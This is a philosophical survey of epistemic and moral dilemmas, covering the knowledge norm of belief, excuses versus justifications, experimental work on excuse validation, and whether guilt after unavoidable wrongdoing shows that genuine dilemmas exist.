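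Boult similarly holds that an epistemic excuse requires the believer to have exercised a cognitive ability. Littlejohn can also handle the Bertrand case, since he requires an excused person to have used her rational capacities well. In his reply to Brown, *A justification for excuses*, he nevertheless expects most readers to sympathize with her criticisms. On all these views, whether someone is excused depends on how well she thought on that occasion. This helps with the complaint about credit, but it also makes being excused very similar to what other philosophers call being justified.

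### Whether the distinction does any work

Daniel Greco argued in 2021 that the distinction between justification and excuse has no clear use in epistemology. It is useful in law and ethics because it affects what other people may do. If a man is justified in breaking down your door to put out a fire, a passer-by may help him and you should not stop him. If there is no fire and he has made a reasonable mistake, you may stop him, and the passer-by should tell him the truth instead of helping. A belief alone does not interfere with other people in this way, so it is harder to find anything that depends on whether Mary's belief is justified or merely excused.

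One suggestion is that other people may share a justified belief but should not share an excused one. For example, a museum guard who knows about the copy should not agree with Mary that the copy is Victorian. But the guard can work this out from knowing that her belief is false, without using the idea of an excuse.

The distinction matters more when a reasonable belief is true but is not knowledge. Suppose someone reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. On the view that only knowledge is justified, she has broken a norm and needs an excuse. Greco can ask what would change if we called her belief justified and added that she was lucky. Either way, nobody should trust her less. Hughes reports that Greco suspects philosophers who agree about when to withdraw trust may disagree only verbally about which norms there are.

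This suspicion depends on the assumption that a difference between norms must affect how people treat each other. Hughes denies this and appeals to the knowledge norm to explain why rationality matters. Greco's challenge is still fair against anyone who uses the distinction only to deflect counterexamples. If the distinction makes no difference to what anyone should think or do, there is little reason to insist that the thieves are excused rather than justified.

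### The thief who suspends judgement

Hughes agrees that the thieves' rationality excuses their violation of the knowledge norm. But his objection about the thief who suspends judgement for no reason applies to the excuse view too. An excuse explains why we should not blame a thief for believing that he has a Brueghel, but not why there seems to be something wrong with a thief who doesn't believe it.

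Williamson might reply that this thief breaks the tertiary norm, because a person disposed to comply with the knowledge norm would have believed that the painting was genuine. But an extreme version of Lasonen-Aarnio's sceptic, who believes nothing at all, also has that disposition. She complies perfectly, and like the thief she would suspend judgement. Strengthening the norm to "believe something if and only if you know it", as Heil does, does not help. Knowledge requires belief, so a person who believes nothing also knows nothing and satisfies the stronger norm too.

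Williamson needs a norm in favour of gaining knowledge, as well as one against believing without it, to criticize the thief who suspends judgement. Hughes faces the same difficulty, because his derivation of the rationality norm from the knowledge norm strictly supports only a disposition to avoid beliefs that are not knowledge, which the sceptic has. The rationality norm can require the thieves to believe something only if it rests partly on the value of having knowledge.

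Defenders of the excuse view can also criticize the thief without finding another norm. They could adopt Gardner's condition and say that he is unjustified in suspending judgement because he has no reason to do so. Or they could agree with Lasonen-Aarnio that he is open to criticism for passing up knowledge. Either reply avoids the dilemma, but defenders must then admit that a thief's thinking can go wrong in ways other than breaking the knowledge norm.

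### What makes a violation blameless

Brown considers several alternatives to Williamson's general account of blameless violation that might cover both action and belief, and finds problems with all of them. She sets aside cases in which someone does not know what the norms are or a weightier norm takes precedence. In a footnote she adds that dilemmas may need separate treatment, because someone who is blameless for being in a dilemma might be blameless for whatever they then do.

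A person can be to blame for breaking a norm even if she believes that she is complying with it. This counts against the simplest account, on which that belief makes her blameless. Suppose a teacher reads on a label that a dish contains peanuts, refuses to believe it, and gives the dish to a child with a peanut allergy. She is to blame, even though she thinks she is doing no harm. Merely lacking the belief that she is breaking the norm would not excuse her either. If her evidence were evenly balanced and she suspended judgement about the peanuts, she would still be to blame for serving the dish.

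The account might require her belief to be a good one. If a good belief is one that meets the norm of belief, and only knowledge meets it, the account never excuses anyone, because a person who breaks a norm while believing that she is complying has a false belief, which is not knowledge. If the account requires only a *blameless* belief, it is circular, because it explains blameless violation in terms of a blameless violation of the norm of belief. It also leads to a regress. The thieves would be blameless for believing that they have a Brueghel only if they blamelessly believed that this belief met the norm. That second belief is false too, so they would need a third, and so on.

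Other accounts, which appeal to what the person knows or what her evidence supports, face counterexamples. One account holds that she is blameless if she does not *know* that she is breaking the norm. But the teacher might believe, truly and on excellent evidence, that a sandwich contains peanuts, yet be right only by luck and so not know it. If she hands it to the allergic child anyway, her lack of knowledge is no excuse. Another account holds that she is blameless if she is probably complying with the norm. But if there is a 95 per cent chance that a sweet contains no peanuts, giving it to the child will probably harm nobody, and she still should not do it. Some philosophers would answer that justification demands stronger evidence when more is at stake, but this is controversial.

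These accounts also imply that some blameless people are to blame. Brown uses Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor who can give her patient drug A, B or C, or do nothing. Jill knows that B would partly cure him, that doing nothing would leave him incurable, and that one of A and C would cure him completely while the other would kill him. She doesn't know which is which. She gives him B. If she ought to do whatever is in fact best for him, she knows that she is not doing what she ought, but nobody would blame her. Knowingly breaking a norm is therefore sometimes blameless, so the neurologist might be blameless too.

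Brown constructs similar cases for belief. Suppose the norm were to believe something if and only if it is true. Jill should suspend judgement about whether drug A would kill the patient, although she knows that one of the two answers is true and that she breaks the norm by not believing it. A detective could be in the same position with a norm of believing whatever her evidence supports, if a colleague convinced her that the evidence supported either a suspect's guilt or his innocence, with an even chance of each. Brown finds it much harder to construct such a case for the knowledge norm, because whether a belief would be knowledge depends on how the person came to hold it.

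Decision theory handles Jill's case well. On this account, a person is blameless if her choice has the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80, no treatment 0 and death −1,000. Giving either A or C has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, while giving B has a value of 80 and giving nothing has a value of 0. Jill is blameless because she chooses B, the option with the highest expected value.

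But this account gives the wrong results for belief, even if the only values that count are epistemic. Brown imagines a god who, if he exists, gives those who believe in him the means to acquire a great deal of knowledge. Suppose this has a value of 100, a false belief in him has a value of −1, and the evidence makes his existence 50% likely. Believing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, far more than suspending judgement. If he does not exist, someone who believed in him for the sake of this reward would violate the knowledge norm and be to blame for it, even though her belief had the highest expected value.

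Brown does not discuss dispositions in this paper, but Jill's case is also a problem for Williamson. Giving B is certain to break the norm of doing what is best for the patient, so a doctor disposed to comply with that norm might gamble on A or C instead. Heil says in general terms that people with the right dispositions are also sensitive to other norms. If a good doctor is sensitive to the norm against killing patients, for example, that would explain Jill's choice, but her excuse would then no longer come only from the norm she broke.

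None of this shows that the thieves are to blame. They have strong evidence that they are complying with the knowledge norm, and their mistake puts no allergic child at risk. But Brown's results make it harder to generalize from the thieves' case to a rule about who is blameless, and a dilemmist needs such a rule to settle less obvious cases.

### Experiments on excuse validation

Many philosophers reject the knowledge norm because the thieves don't seem to have broken any rule. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw (2015) tested whether people's judgments about such cases can be trusted. They gave each of 153 Americans one of five stories about someone who breaks a rule through no fault of her own. In one, Doreen is driving home from the mechanic at 60 miles per hour, but her faulty speedometer shows 55, which is the limit.

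The results included only participants who had correctly stated both the speed limit and Doreen's speed, or the equivalent facts in the other stories. Across the five stories, 92 per cent said that nobody should criticize the person, but only half agreed that she had acted incorrectly in any sense. When Turri and Blouw simply asked another 150 people whether she had broken the rules, 56 per cent said yes. They use the term "excuse validation" for this tendency to deny that a blameless rule-breaker has broken a rule.

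People seem to engage in excuse validation when a story includes the details that make someone innocent, as philosophers' examples usually do. A general reluctance to accuse people does not explain it. In another experiment, participants read a bare description of a chess player who took 45 seconds to make a move when the rules allowed 30. In some versions, he believed he had 60 seconds or had been tricked into believing it. Only two of the 95 participants denied that he had broken the rules.

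Turri and Blouw think that saying "she broke the rules" sounds like blaming her, so people deny that she did to avoid being unfair. When they asked 58 participants to choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91 per cent chose the first. In another experiment, participants could first say that the violation was unintentional, and 83 per cent then answered yes when asked simply whether the rules had been broken.

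Seventy-one participants read about Andrew, a ship's technician who sends the wrong signal because of a misprint in his manual. Of these, 29 said that he did not break the rules and then, on the next screen, said that he broke them unintentionally. It made no significant difference whether his mistake started a war or only required head office to update a database.

In a later study, also called *Excuse Validation*, Turri repeated the test with 329 Korean and American adults. Overall, 47 per cent said that the person broke the rule, 69 per cent that he broke it unintentionally and 17 per cent that he could be blamed. The two nationalities did not differ significantly. Older participants were more likely to deny that he had broken the rule, though Turri wants to see this replicated before anyone tries to explain it. Since 31 per cent denied even an unintentional violation, Turri doubts that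 politeness fully explains the denials. He suggests that some people feel so strongly that rule-breakers deserve punishment that they cannot admit that a blameless person has broken a rule.

The thieves' case has every feature that produces excuse validation. They reasonably believe they are following the norm, but they are breaking it because of something the police have hidden from them. If roughly half of people deny that Doreen was speeding, a feeling that the thieves have broken no norm is weak evidence against the knowledge norm. Philosophers may be susceptible too. Turri and Blouw cite studies in which the wording or order of examples influenced professional philosophers' moral judgements.

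But the participants knew there was a speed limit because the story told them, whereas philosophers disagree about whether there is a knowledge norm. Someone who denies that the thieves broke such a norm may therefore be right. Excuse validation can explain away an intuition only if there is some other reason to accept the norm.

Experiments on assertion might provide indirect evidence about norms of belief. Markus Kneer reported in 2018 that people tended to think speakers should assert certain false propositions, which would count against a rule of asserting only what is true. According to *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, later studies found a flaw in the design, and correcting it restored the earlier evidence for such a rule. This evidence is only indirect because a false assertion, unlike a private belief, can mislead other people.

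Excuse validation also does not answer Hughes's objection. It may explain why people hesitate to say that the thieves were wrong to believe they had a Brueghel, but not why people would criticize a thief who suspended judgement for no reason, since that thief complied with the knowledge norm.

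## Blamelessness when the thinker can see the conflict

The thieves have the simplest excuse, which is that they did not know. Someone who can see that she is breaking a norm cannot use that excuse, and knowing usually makes her more blameworthy. A driver does not defend himself by saying he knew he was speeding. But nobody would blame Jill for giving her patient drug B, although she knew it was not the best drug for him. So some defences must be open to people who know they are breaking a norm.

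### One error in a million

The author whose fact-checkers found exactly one mistake among a million of her beliefs falls between the thieves and the neurologist, because she knows that she is breaking the knowledge norm but not which belief breaks it. If the fact-checkers' report bears equally on all her beliefs, each has a 999,999 in a million chance of being true.

She can be sure of avoiding the error only by giving up all million beliefs, and she would then lose 999,999 true ones. If she gives up only a thousand at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of removing the false one, and she loses at least 999 true beliefs. To have an even chance of removing the error, she would have to give up half a million.

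Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false one −1 and having no belief 0. Keeping all her beliefs then scores 999,999 − 1 = 999,998, and dropping them all scores 0. If a false belief scored −c instead, keeping any one belief would have an expected value of 0.999999 − 0.000001c. She would do better by giving up a belief only if c were more than 999,999, that is, if a false belief were about a million times as bad as a true one is good.

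These sums measure accuracy, not the number of norm violations. If she keeps all her beliefs, she breaks the knowledge norm at least once. She need not break the rationality norm if Littlejohn (2024) is right that a thinker can rationally believe a set of propositions she knows to be inconsistent. If she drops all her beliefs, she complies with the knowledge norm, but on the reading that produces dilemmas she breaks the rationality norm once for each belief.

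She may break the knowledge norm far more than once. Suppose she knew each of the 999,999 truths. Since she also knows that exactly one of the million beliefs is false, she could deduce that the remaining one is false. But nobody can find the mistake in a book by reasoning from the fact that it contains one. So either deduction from many known truths does not always give knowledge, or she does not know all 999,999. Hong argues in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* that if we want to keep the principle that such deduction always gives knowledge, the most plausible conclusion is that we do not know much in any given context. On that view, many of the author's true beliefs may also break the knowledge norm, although only one belief breaks the weaker norm against believing what is false.

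When it comes to the false belief itself, the author is as ignorant as the thieves. She has excellent evidence for it and cannot tell it from her other beliefs. But not knowing where the violation lies is not always an excuse. If a pharmacist learns that one of the million bottles in her warehouse contains poison, but not which one, any given bottle is almost certainly safe. She still has to withdraw them all, because if she goes on selling them and someone is poisoned, she will be to blame for the death. The author can keep her beliefs because she would lose a great deal and gain very little by giving them up. Part of her defence is therefore that she chose the lesser evil, and a person who knew exactly which norm she was breaking could say the same.

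Hughes would reject this part of her defence, because he thinks breaches of the two norms are bad in ways too different to weigh against each other. Breaking the rationality norm reflects badly on how a person thinks, whereas breaking the knowledge norm may only mean that her thinking turned out badly this time. If he is right, the sums do not show that the author was justified in keeping her beliefs, and her defence has to rely on her ignorance.

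### Inability, necessity and duress

In "A Plea for Excuses", J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses by what a person admits. Someone who justifies an act denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it denies only that she was fully responsible. As Hughes puts it, "only wrongdoing needs excusing", so a thinker who offers an excuse has already admitted a violation.

Three defences are available to people who knew what they were doing. A lifeguard who was locked in a shed while a swimmer drowned can plead inability. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship can plead necessity, because he did less harm than he prevented. A bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun to his head can plead duress. Lawyers often treat necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse. Under the German criminal code, a person does not act unlawfully if she protects an interest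 that substantially outweighs the one she harms. If she breaks the law to avert a danger to her own life or that of someone close to her, she acts unlawfully but without guilt.

Every attitude the neurologist could take about state S is wrong, so inability excuses her for violating some requirement, but not for the particular violation she commits. Suppose she believes that her brain is in state S, and a colleague points out that she can see that this is false. She would be mistaken to answer that she could not help it, because she could have suspended judgement. To answer her colleague fully, she has to add that the alternatives were no better.

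The pilot, Aisha, is in a similar position, since she can either keep her conclusion or drop it. She can claim a more ordinary inability as an excuse only if she is psychologically unable to do one of these. For example, she might see so clearly how her conclusion follows that she cannot stop believing it, whatever her co-pilot tells her.

Necessity fits the pilot better. If Christensen is right that suspending judgement is less irrational than carrying on, a pilot who suspends judgement has taken the lesser evil. A neurologist whose options are all equally bad has no lesser evil to take. She can say only that she did no worse than she had to, which is a weaker defence than the captain has for what he did with his cargo.

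John Turri's case of the mathematicians, which Hughes retells, falls between these two. A hundred of the world's best mathematicians have spent hours discussing whether certain axioms entail a certain claim. You poll them as they leave, and each tells you only that you shouldn't suspend judgement. Nothing you have heard supports either answer, so you should neither believe nor disbelieve that the axioms entail the claim. Since the experts have also advised against suspending judgement, Turri reluctantly concludes that you have no acceptable option. Even if he is right, you seem to have a good plea of necessity if you suspend judgement, because it is hard to see how guessing could be better. Flowerree argues that suspending judgement is rational despite the experts' advice, in which case you need no defence.

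If a plea of necessity succeeds, the pilot was justified in suspending judgement. Whether that made one option right, and so removed the dilemma, depends on whether a justified act can still break a norm. When the driver crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance through, perhaps the rule has an unwritten exception and he did not break it, or perhaps he broke it for a very good reason. Hughes takes the second view of someone who breaks a lunch promise to help a stranger having a severe asthma attack. This person should obviously help, but still violates an obligation.

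If necessity works like an exception, the pilot who suspends judgement violates no norm, and there is no dilemma. If it works like a good reason for breaking a rule, she still violates a norm. Christensen would then count her case as a dilemma, but Simion (2024) would not, because one of the norms takes precedence. The second account fits Aisha's situation better, because her beliefs still conflict with logic if she keeps her premises and drops the conclusion. She can say that she did the most sensible thing, but she can't say that nothing was wrong with it, as Austin's definition of a justification would require.

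Duress is harder to find in a purely epistemic conflict, because neither norm involves a threat. The pilot may crash if she is wrong about the fuel, but that is a reason to land at Casablanca, not to think that she has too little fuel for Marrakesh. A threat from outside the conflict can still bear on a belief. In one of Hughes's examples, a kidnapper will kill his captive unless you suspend judgement about whether a tree is growing out of your office floor, though you can see that there is none. In another, a wealthy eccentric offers you $100,000 to do the same thing. Morally, a threat to someone's life excuses far more than a bribe does. But your evidence about the tree is the same in both cases, so suspending judgement fits it equally badly. If the threat excuses you epistemically and the bribe does not, the difference must come from something other than the evidence.

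### Dilemmas of the thinker's own making

People have a weaker defence when they caused their own predicament. German law can excuse someone who breaks the law to avert a danger, but it can deny her that excuse if she caused the danger herself. Similarly, someone who makes the two incompatible promises to Jack and Jill can hardly plead that nobody could have kept both.

Christensen describes a case close to a self-made epistemic dilemma. A man volunteers for an experiment with a drug that ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles without their noticing. It affects 80 per cent of people, who then almost always get the answers wrong. He sips a coffee while reading the consent form and then says he is ready to begin. Before giving him any pills, the experimenters ask what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a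 bull. Then they tell him that the drug was in the coffee. He had agreed to take the drug, but not to take it then or without knowing. If he had knowingly swallowed a pill, he would have chosen to put himself in a position where he could not trust even his best reasoning.

Philosophers deal with such cases by tracing blame back to an earlier choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, a person is directly responsible for something if she meets all the conditions for responsibility at the time. She is derivatively responsible if she fails to meet one of them then but met it at some suitable earlier time. Holly Smith calls the earlier act that leaves a person ignorant a "benighting act". For example, a pilot may take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the controls still on the ground, because she does not know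 it is on. She is to blame for taking off with the lock on if she is to blame for not knowing about it.

Inability can work in the same way as ignorance, but blame can be traced to an earlier choice only if that choice was itself blameworthy. Taking part in research is not usually a fault, so the volunteer who swallows the pill may be blameless both for taking it and for what he then thinks about Ferdinand. A juror who takes the same pill for fun on the morning of a verdict is to blame, but his fault is the moral one of putting the defendant at risk, and tracing cannot make it epistemic.

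Careless inquiry is a better source of epistemic blame because it is itself a failure to look for the truth properly. Hughes argues that it can also create a dilemma, because a belief based on badly gathered evidence is not rational, but neither is suspending judgement once a person has that evidence. This would change the verdict on the defence minister who ordered his staff never to bring him bad news and then forgot the order. He would have no rational attitude to take about his army's honesty, and he could not use inability as an excuse, since his own order put him in that position.

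It is unclear how much a person must realize when she makes the earlier choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Michael Zimmerman hold that blame must always trace back to an act the person consciously believed was wrong as she did it. Both think such acts are rarer than people suppose, so on their view few people who create their own dilemmas would be to blame. Ishtiyaque Haji disagrees. He thinks a woman can be to blame for drinking her third gin and tonic if she believes it is wrong to get drunk, even if the thought does not cross her mind at the time. Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what explicit reasoning could lead them to do, and they cannot reason from a thought they are not having. But then a minister who gave his order without thinking would escape blame because of his thoughtlessness, which is a large part of what people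 would hold against him.

Tracing also allows luck to affect blame. Suppose two neurologists each put on the device for a bet, but one device has a flat battery. They have been equally foolish, but only one ends up with an attitude that breaks a norm. If she is to blame for that attitude as well as for the bet, she is to blame for more than her colleague only because her colleague's battery was flat. It seems fairer to say that each committed one fault, which had worse results for one of them.

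### Believing for good practical reasons

Some people cause themselves to violate an epistemic norm and are right to do so. *Doxastic Dilemmas and Epistemic Blame* (Schmidt 2024) discusses conflicts between what the evidence supports and what it would be better to believe. The thinker can satisfy every epistemic norm in these cases by following her evidence, so they are not epistemic dilemmas. But they are a good test of whether someone with an excellent reason for violating a norm can still be to blame for it.

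Schmidt takes an example from Lindsay Crawford in which a student has good evidence that her roommate dislikes her, but would be quite a bit better off not believing it. Many philosophers think that the evidence then has no real normative force for her. Schmidt reconstructs their argument as follows.

1. She cannot comply with both her epistemic and her practical reasons.
2. So it is not the case that she ought to comply with both.
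3. She ought to comply with her practical reasons.
4. So it is not the case that she ought to comply with her epistemic reasons.

The last step depends on agglomeration, which Schmidt rejects here, as Hughes does for the thieves. But he thinks he owes his opponents some sign that the epistemic norm still applies to her, and he finds that sign in blame.

Schmidt's main example is Dogmatic Dan, whose community will accept him only if he disregards the scientific evidence on some question. The social consequences of refusing are so bad that it is reasonable for him to go along, and he becomes dogmatic as a result. Schmidt says other people can then appropriately trust Dan less, be reluctant to reason with him, and wish he had not believed so badly. Since Dan did what his practical reasons required, he can be to blame only for violating the epistemic norm, so that norm must still apply to him.

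One might object that Dan is to blame for being dogmatic, but not for each dogmatic belief. Schmidt compares him to a coward, who is less to blame when he resists the impulse to run away. Likewise, Dan would be less to blame if he gave up one of his beliefs in response to counterevidence, so how much he is to blame must depend on his beliefs as well as his vice.

Tracing Dan's blame back to his original choice does not support Schmidt's verdict, because that choice was reasonable. Schmidt instead holds Dan directly responsible, arguing that his beliefs still respond to evidence well enough for him to answer for them. But Dan would still lose his community if he changed his mind now. He is rather like the bank clerk while the gun is still at his head, and one might expect duress to excuse him for as long as the threat lasts.

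Schmidt can answer that the clerk's colleagues have no reason to think him dishonest, because almost anyone would have opened the safe, whereas Dan's community has changed the way he thinks. Alex Worsnip suggests that a person has an epistemic excuse for not revising her opinions if, for example, her house is burning down. Schmidt denies that such a practical reason always excuses, but it plausibly does in Worsnip's example, because the person will think as well as ever once the fire is out. The same is true of someone who suspends judgement about the tree to save the kidnapper's captive. Practical pressure may thus excuse a single lapse more easily than a lasting habit, however good the reasons for acquiring the habit.

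It is still doubtful that the reactions to Dan amount to blame. People might trust him less just because he has become unreliable, as Greco does with his mother after the email scam. Schmidt again answers that blame responds to a vice. You have a reason to blame a friend who cancels your plans because he is dishonest, but usually not one who cancels because he is depressed. This answer assumes that people can be to blame for a vice they had good reason to acquire, which is much of what Schmidt needs to prove. He adds that even if "blame" is the wrong word, personal criticism of Dan would be enough to show that the norm matters. That weaker claim is easier to accept, but it is compatible with Dan being blameless.

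### The weighing view

Andrew Reisner and Christopher Howard hold that we can weigh practical reasons against epistemic ones to determine what a person ought to believe overall. If Dan ought overall to go along with his community, a defender of the simplest version of this view would say that he can plead necessity and is not to blame, because he took the lesser evil. Schmidt objects that Dan is still epistemically blameworthy. But the defender can accept that others should trust Dan less and deny that they are blaming him, just as Greco trusts his mother less without blaming her. Schmidt's example therefore refutes the simple version only if we already agree that Dan is to blame.

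A more cautious version grants that Dan violates a genuine epistemic requirement and adds a third, overall "ought" to the epistemic and practical ones. Schmidt objects that this third "ought" adds nothing if it always agrees with the practical one, and that its purpose is unclear if it sometimes disagrees. In a case that Howard borrows from Thomas Kelly, you hear from a reliable source how a film ends, and believing it will spoil the film for you. Howard thinks you ought overall to believe it, because practical drawbacks don't count until they pass a certain threshold, after which nothing else counts. Suppose you could easily take a pill that would erase the belief. Schmidt would say that practically you ought to take the pill and epistemically you ought to keep the belief, and he sees nothing for a third verdict to add.

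Howard replies that the evidence can break ties. Suppose that disbelieving something and suspending judgement about it would be equally good for you, but the evidence against it is excellent. Howard says that you ought overall to disbelieve it. Schmidt answers that such cases are rare and that his two kinds of "ought" already cover them, since you can satisfy both by disbelieving. Schmidt is right, because such a tie involves no conflict.

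The threshold gives the weighing view a better reply. Schmidt says of both the film and the kidnapper that you practically ought to get rid of the belief but epistemically ought to keep it. But saving a captive is clearly worth a lapse in rationality, and it is much less clear that enjoying a film is. Howard can explain this difference by saying that only the captive's life is above the threshold. Schmidt could answer that bad habits of thought also do practical harm, which may outweigh two hours' pleasure. That would work for someone like Dan, whose whole way of thinking has changed, but not for someone who takes a pill that erases one belief and has no other effect.

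## Guilt and regret after unavoidable moral wrongdoing

Schmidt treats blame as a sign that an epistemic norm still applies to Dogmatic Dan, even though he had good reason to break it. Moral philosophers have used guilt in a similar way since the 1960s. If someone who did the best she could is right to feel guilty afterwards, that suggests she did something wrong, and perhaps that she could not have avoided doing wrong. They call such guilt a residue of the conflict, and the inference from it to the existence of dilemmas the residue argument.

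### The argument from guilt

Sartre's student had lost his brother in the German offensive of 1940 and wanted to avenge him, but his mother had nobody else. He will probably feel guilty about abandoning her if he joins the Free French forces, or about not fighting if he stays, and in either case the guilt seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the reasoning behind this example.

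1. Whatever he does, it will be fitting for him to feel guilty about it.
2. It is fitting to feel guilty about something only if it was wrong.
3. So whatever he does, he will do something wrong.

In the relevant sense, an emotion is fitting when it represents things accurately. Portmore's *Deserving to Suffer* gives the example of fear, which is fitting when its object is dangerous. A dangerous animal does not deserve fear in the way a kind person deserves gratitude, but fearing it is not a mistake. The argument requires only that guilt be fitting, not that anyone feel it. Sophie's dilemma would be no less real if she were too shocked to feel anything after the Nazi doctor made her choose between her children.

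Sophie's case supports the argument better than the student's does, because she has the same duty to protect each of her children, so neither duty can outweigh the other. Someone could say that one of the student's duties does outweigh the other, and that he is unsure which only because he cannot tell how much difference he would make to the war. Even Simion, who doubts that there are epistemic dilemmas, accepts that Sophie faces a genuine moral dilemma.

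Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie's duty, all things considered, is to save one child or the other, which she can do. We already think this way about a bystander who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. However, the bystander merely fails to save somebody, while Sophie has to pick out a child for the doctor to kill. Saying that either option will do is less natural when both seem forbidden than when both seem required.

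### Williams, van Fraassen and Marcus

Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Discovering that two of your beliefs cannot both be true weakens at least one of them, and once you have decided which is false, you do not miss it. By contrast, someone who wants both to work abroad and to live near her family may choose to go and still want to live near them. Williams thinks moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, because the "ought" that a person does not act on can survive her decision.

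Williams's example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play has a duty to save his daughter and a duty to lead the Greek army to Troy. He sacrifices her so that the fleet can sail. He may lie awake at night even if he is sure that he acted for the best. Williams speaks mostly of regret and does not say that Agamemnon must feel guilty. Williams infers only that Agamemnon's duty to his daughter remained even though his other duty overrode it.

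Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. This seems right, since defeated reasons often give us no grounds for regret. A person who accepts the better of two jobs had some reason to take the other, but she need not regret turning it down. Williams says that decent people are disposed to feel regret after moral conflicts, and that an admirable moral agent cannot be very different from a decent person. But we might value this disposition even if the regret it produces is sometimes mistaken.

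In 1973, van Fraassen questioned the assumption that what ought to happen is whatever would be best on the whole, which implies that an outweighed duty was never what the person ought to do. He suggested that "ought" can instead reflect commands that are in force, whether they come from conscience, the law or a promise. Two such commands can be in force at once even if nobody could obey both. Someone who disobeys either has failed to do something she ought to have done, and van Fraassen is one of the philosophers who take guilt as a sign of this.

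In 1980 Marcus made a similar argument about a doctor with two patients, a case that Greenspan (1983) retells. Both patients need him equally and he can save only one. He faces no uncertainty, since he knows that he ought to save each of them. Marcus denies that this makes his moral code inconsistent. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arose. She compares the doctor's code to a silly card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones. A red ace and a black two would beat each other, but the rules are consistent because those cards might never be played against each other.

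This kind of consistency is not much help to a person in a dilemma. A defence lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court, and these duties conflict if her client commits perjury. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is no comfort to her that in some other world no client ever lies. But Marcus invokes consistency for a different purpose, to argue that the lawyer cannot dismiss her guilt by blaming a defective set of rules.

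Marcus adds that dilemmas give us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer arise. The doctor's hospital can hire more staff, the legal profession can clarify what lawyers must do about perjury, and anyone can be more careful about making promises. She thinks guilt helps motivate such changes, and that people who learned to see nothing wrong in what they had done would have less incentive to make them.

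Opponents can reply that the doctor's regret about a dead patient already gives him a strong reason to ask for more staff. A useful emotion may also be inaccurate. An exaggerated fear of sharks could save lives by keeping swimmers out of a dangerous current, but it would still overstate the danger from sharks. Marcus's claim shows why we might not want to talk people out of their guilt, but it does not establish that guilt is fitting.

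### Regret instead of guilt

The usual objection to the first premise is that regret is fitting after a moral conflict and guilt is not. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, says that regret is appropriate whenever some good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have prevented it. A person can regret a fire at her neighbour's house even though she had nothing to do with it. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Sartre's student can likewise regret living in a world where he had to choose between his mother and his country.

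Defenders of dilemmas may answer that the student should feel remorse, not just regret. McConnell replies that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. On the standard account, remorse is fitting only when a person has done something wrong, so anyone who says that the student ought to feel remorse whatever he does has already assumed that he does wrong whatever he does.

Philippa Foot raised a related objection in 1983. People sometimes feel guilty about giving away a dead relative's belongings without believing that they are wronging anyone, so feeling guilty is poor evidence of wrongdoing. Foot also separates two senses of "ought". The first refers to obligations, such as promises, which can conflict. The second refers to what would be best to do, all things considered, and cannot apply to two incompatible acts. She can therefore grant that Agamemnon breaks an obligation while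 denying that he ought, in the second sense, to do two incompatible things.

McConnell's charge of begging the question is not decisive by itself. The premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion, so the issue is whether the claim that guilt is fitting has independent support. Dilemmists think it does. If Sophie said afterwards that she was sorry about her daughter but had nothing to reproach herself with, many people would find her reaction disturbing or even repellent.

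Such a reaction would be some evidence about Sophie's character, but it is weaker evidence that guilt would be accurate. With other emotions, too, what a decent person would feel can differ from what is accurate. A cruel joke at a funeral may be very funny even though a decent person would not be amused by it. Conversely, a loving mother may be unable to avoid guilt about her child's death, and we may think badly of a mother who felt none, even though guilt would represent her as having done something she did not do.

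Closer observation of what people feel would not resolve this. In *Sentimentalism and Moral Dilemmas*, Szigeti imagines that psychologists discover clear differences between ordinary guilt and what people in Sophie's position feel. An opponent of dilemmas could say that these people feel regret because regret is fitting. A dilemmist could reply that guilt is fitting and that the horror of the situation has distorted their reactions. Both explanations would remain open because emotions, like perceptions, can misrepresent things.

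*How Should One Feel?*, a doctoral dissertation from 2002, goes further than McConnell. It challenges three defences of guilt, remorse and regret after a dilemma and argues that a truly admirable person would not feel them. One defence is that these emotions show our commitment to the values we could not act on, and another is that they result naturally from a good moral upbringing. Neither gives any reason to think that the emotions are accurate. The third is that they are a response to the wrongness of what the person did. They would then be accurate only if she did something wrong, so this defence cannot be used to prove that she did.

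### Doubt and advice

McConnell also argues that people's behaviour in hard cases counts against the existence of genuine moral dilemmas. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Isabella, who is about to become a nun, can save her brother's life only by sleeping with the official who condemned him. If she refuses and her brother dies, she may wonder for years whether she did the right thing. McConnell says that if she were in a genuine dilemma, she would have nothing to wonder about, because she must have done something wrong. Similarly, Sartre's student asked for advice, which would have little point if the only correct answer were that he ought to take both options.

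A dilemmist can reply that people rarely know whether their dilemma is genuine. Isabella can reasonably worry that she missed an acceptable option. McConnell answers that if such doubt is always reasonable, we never have grounds for thinking that a particular conflict is genuine. If it is sometimes unreasonable, dilemmists have to say when, and they are likely to condemn people whose doubts seem sensible.

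The weak point in McConnell's argument is the assumption that reasonable doubt about whether a conflict is genuine leaves no grounds for thinking it is. A historian may have good evidence that a letter is authentic and still sensibly ask a colleague to check it. Dilemmists can likewise have good but inconclusive reasons for thinking that Isabella had no acceptable option. People also ask for advice about matters other than which option is right, such as how to break the news to a parent or make amends.

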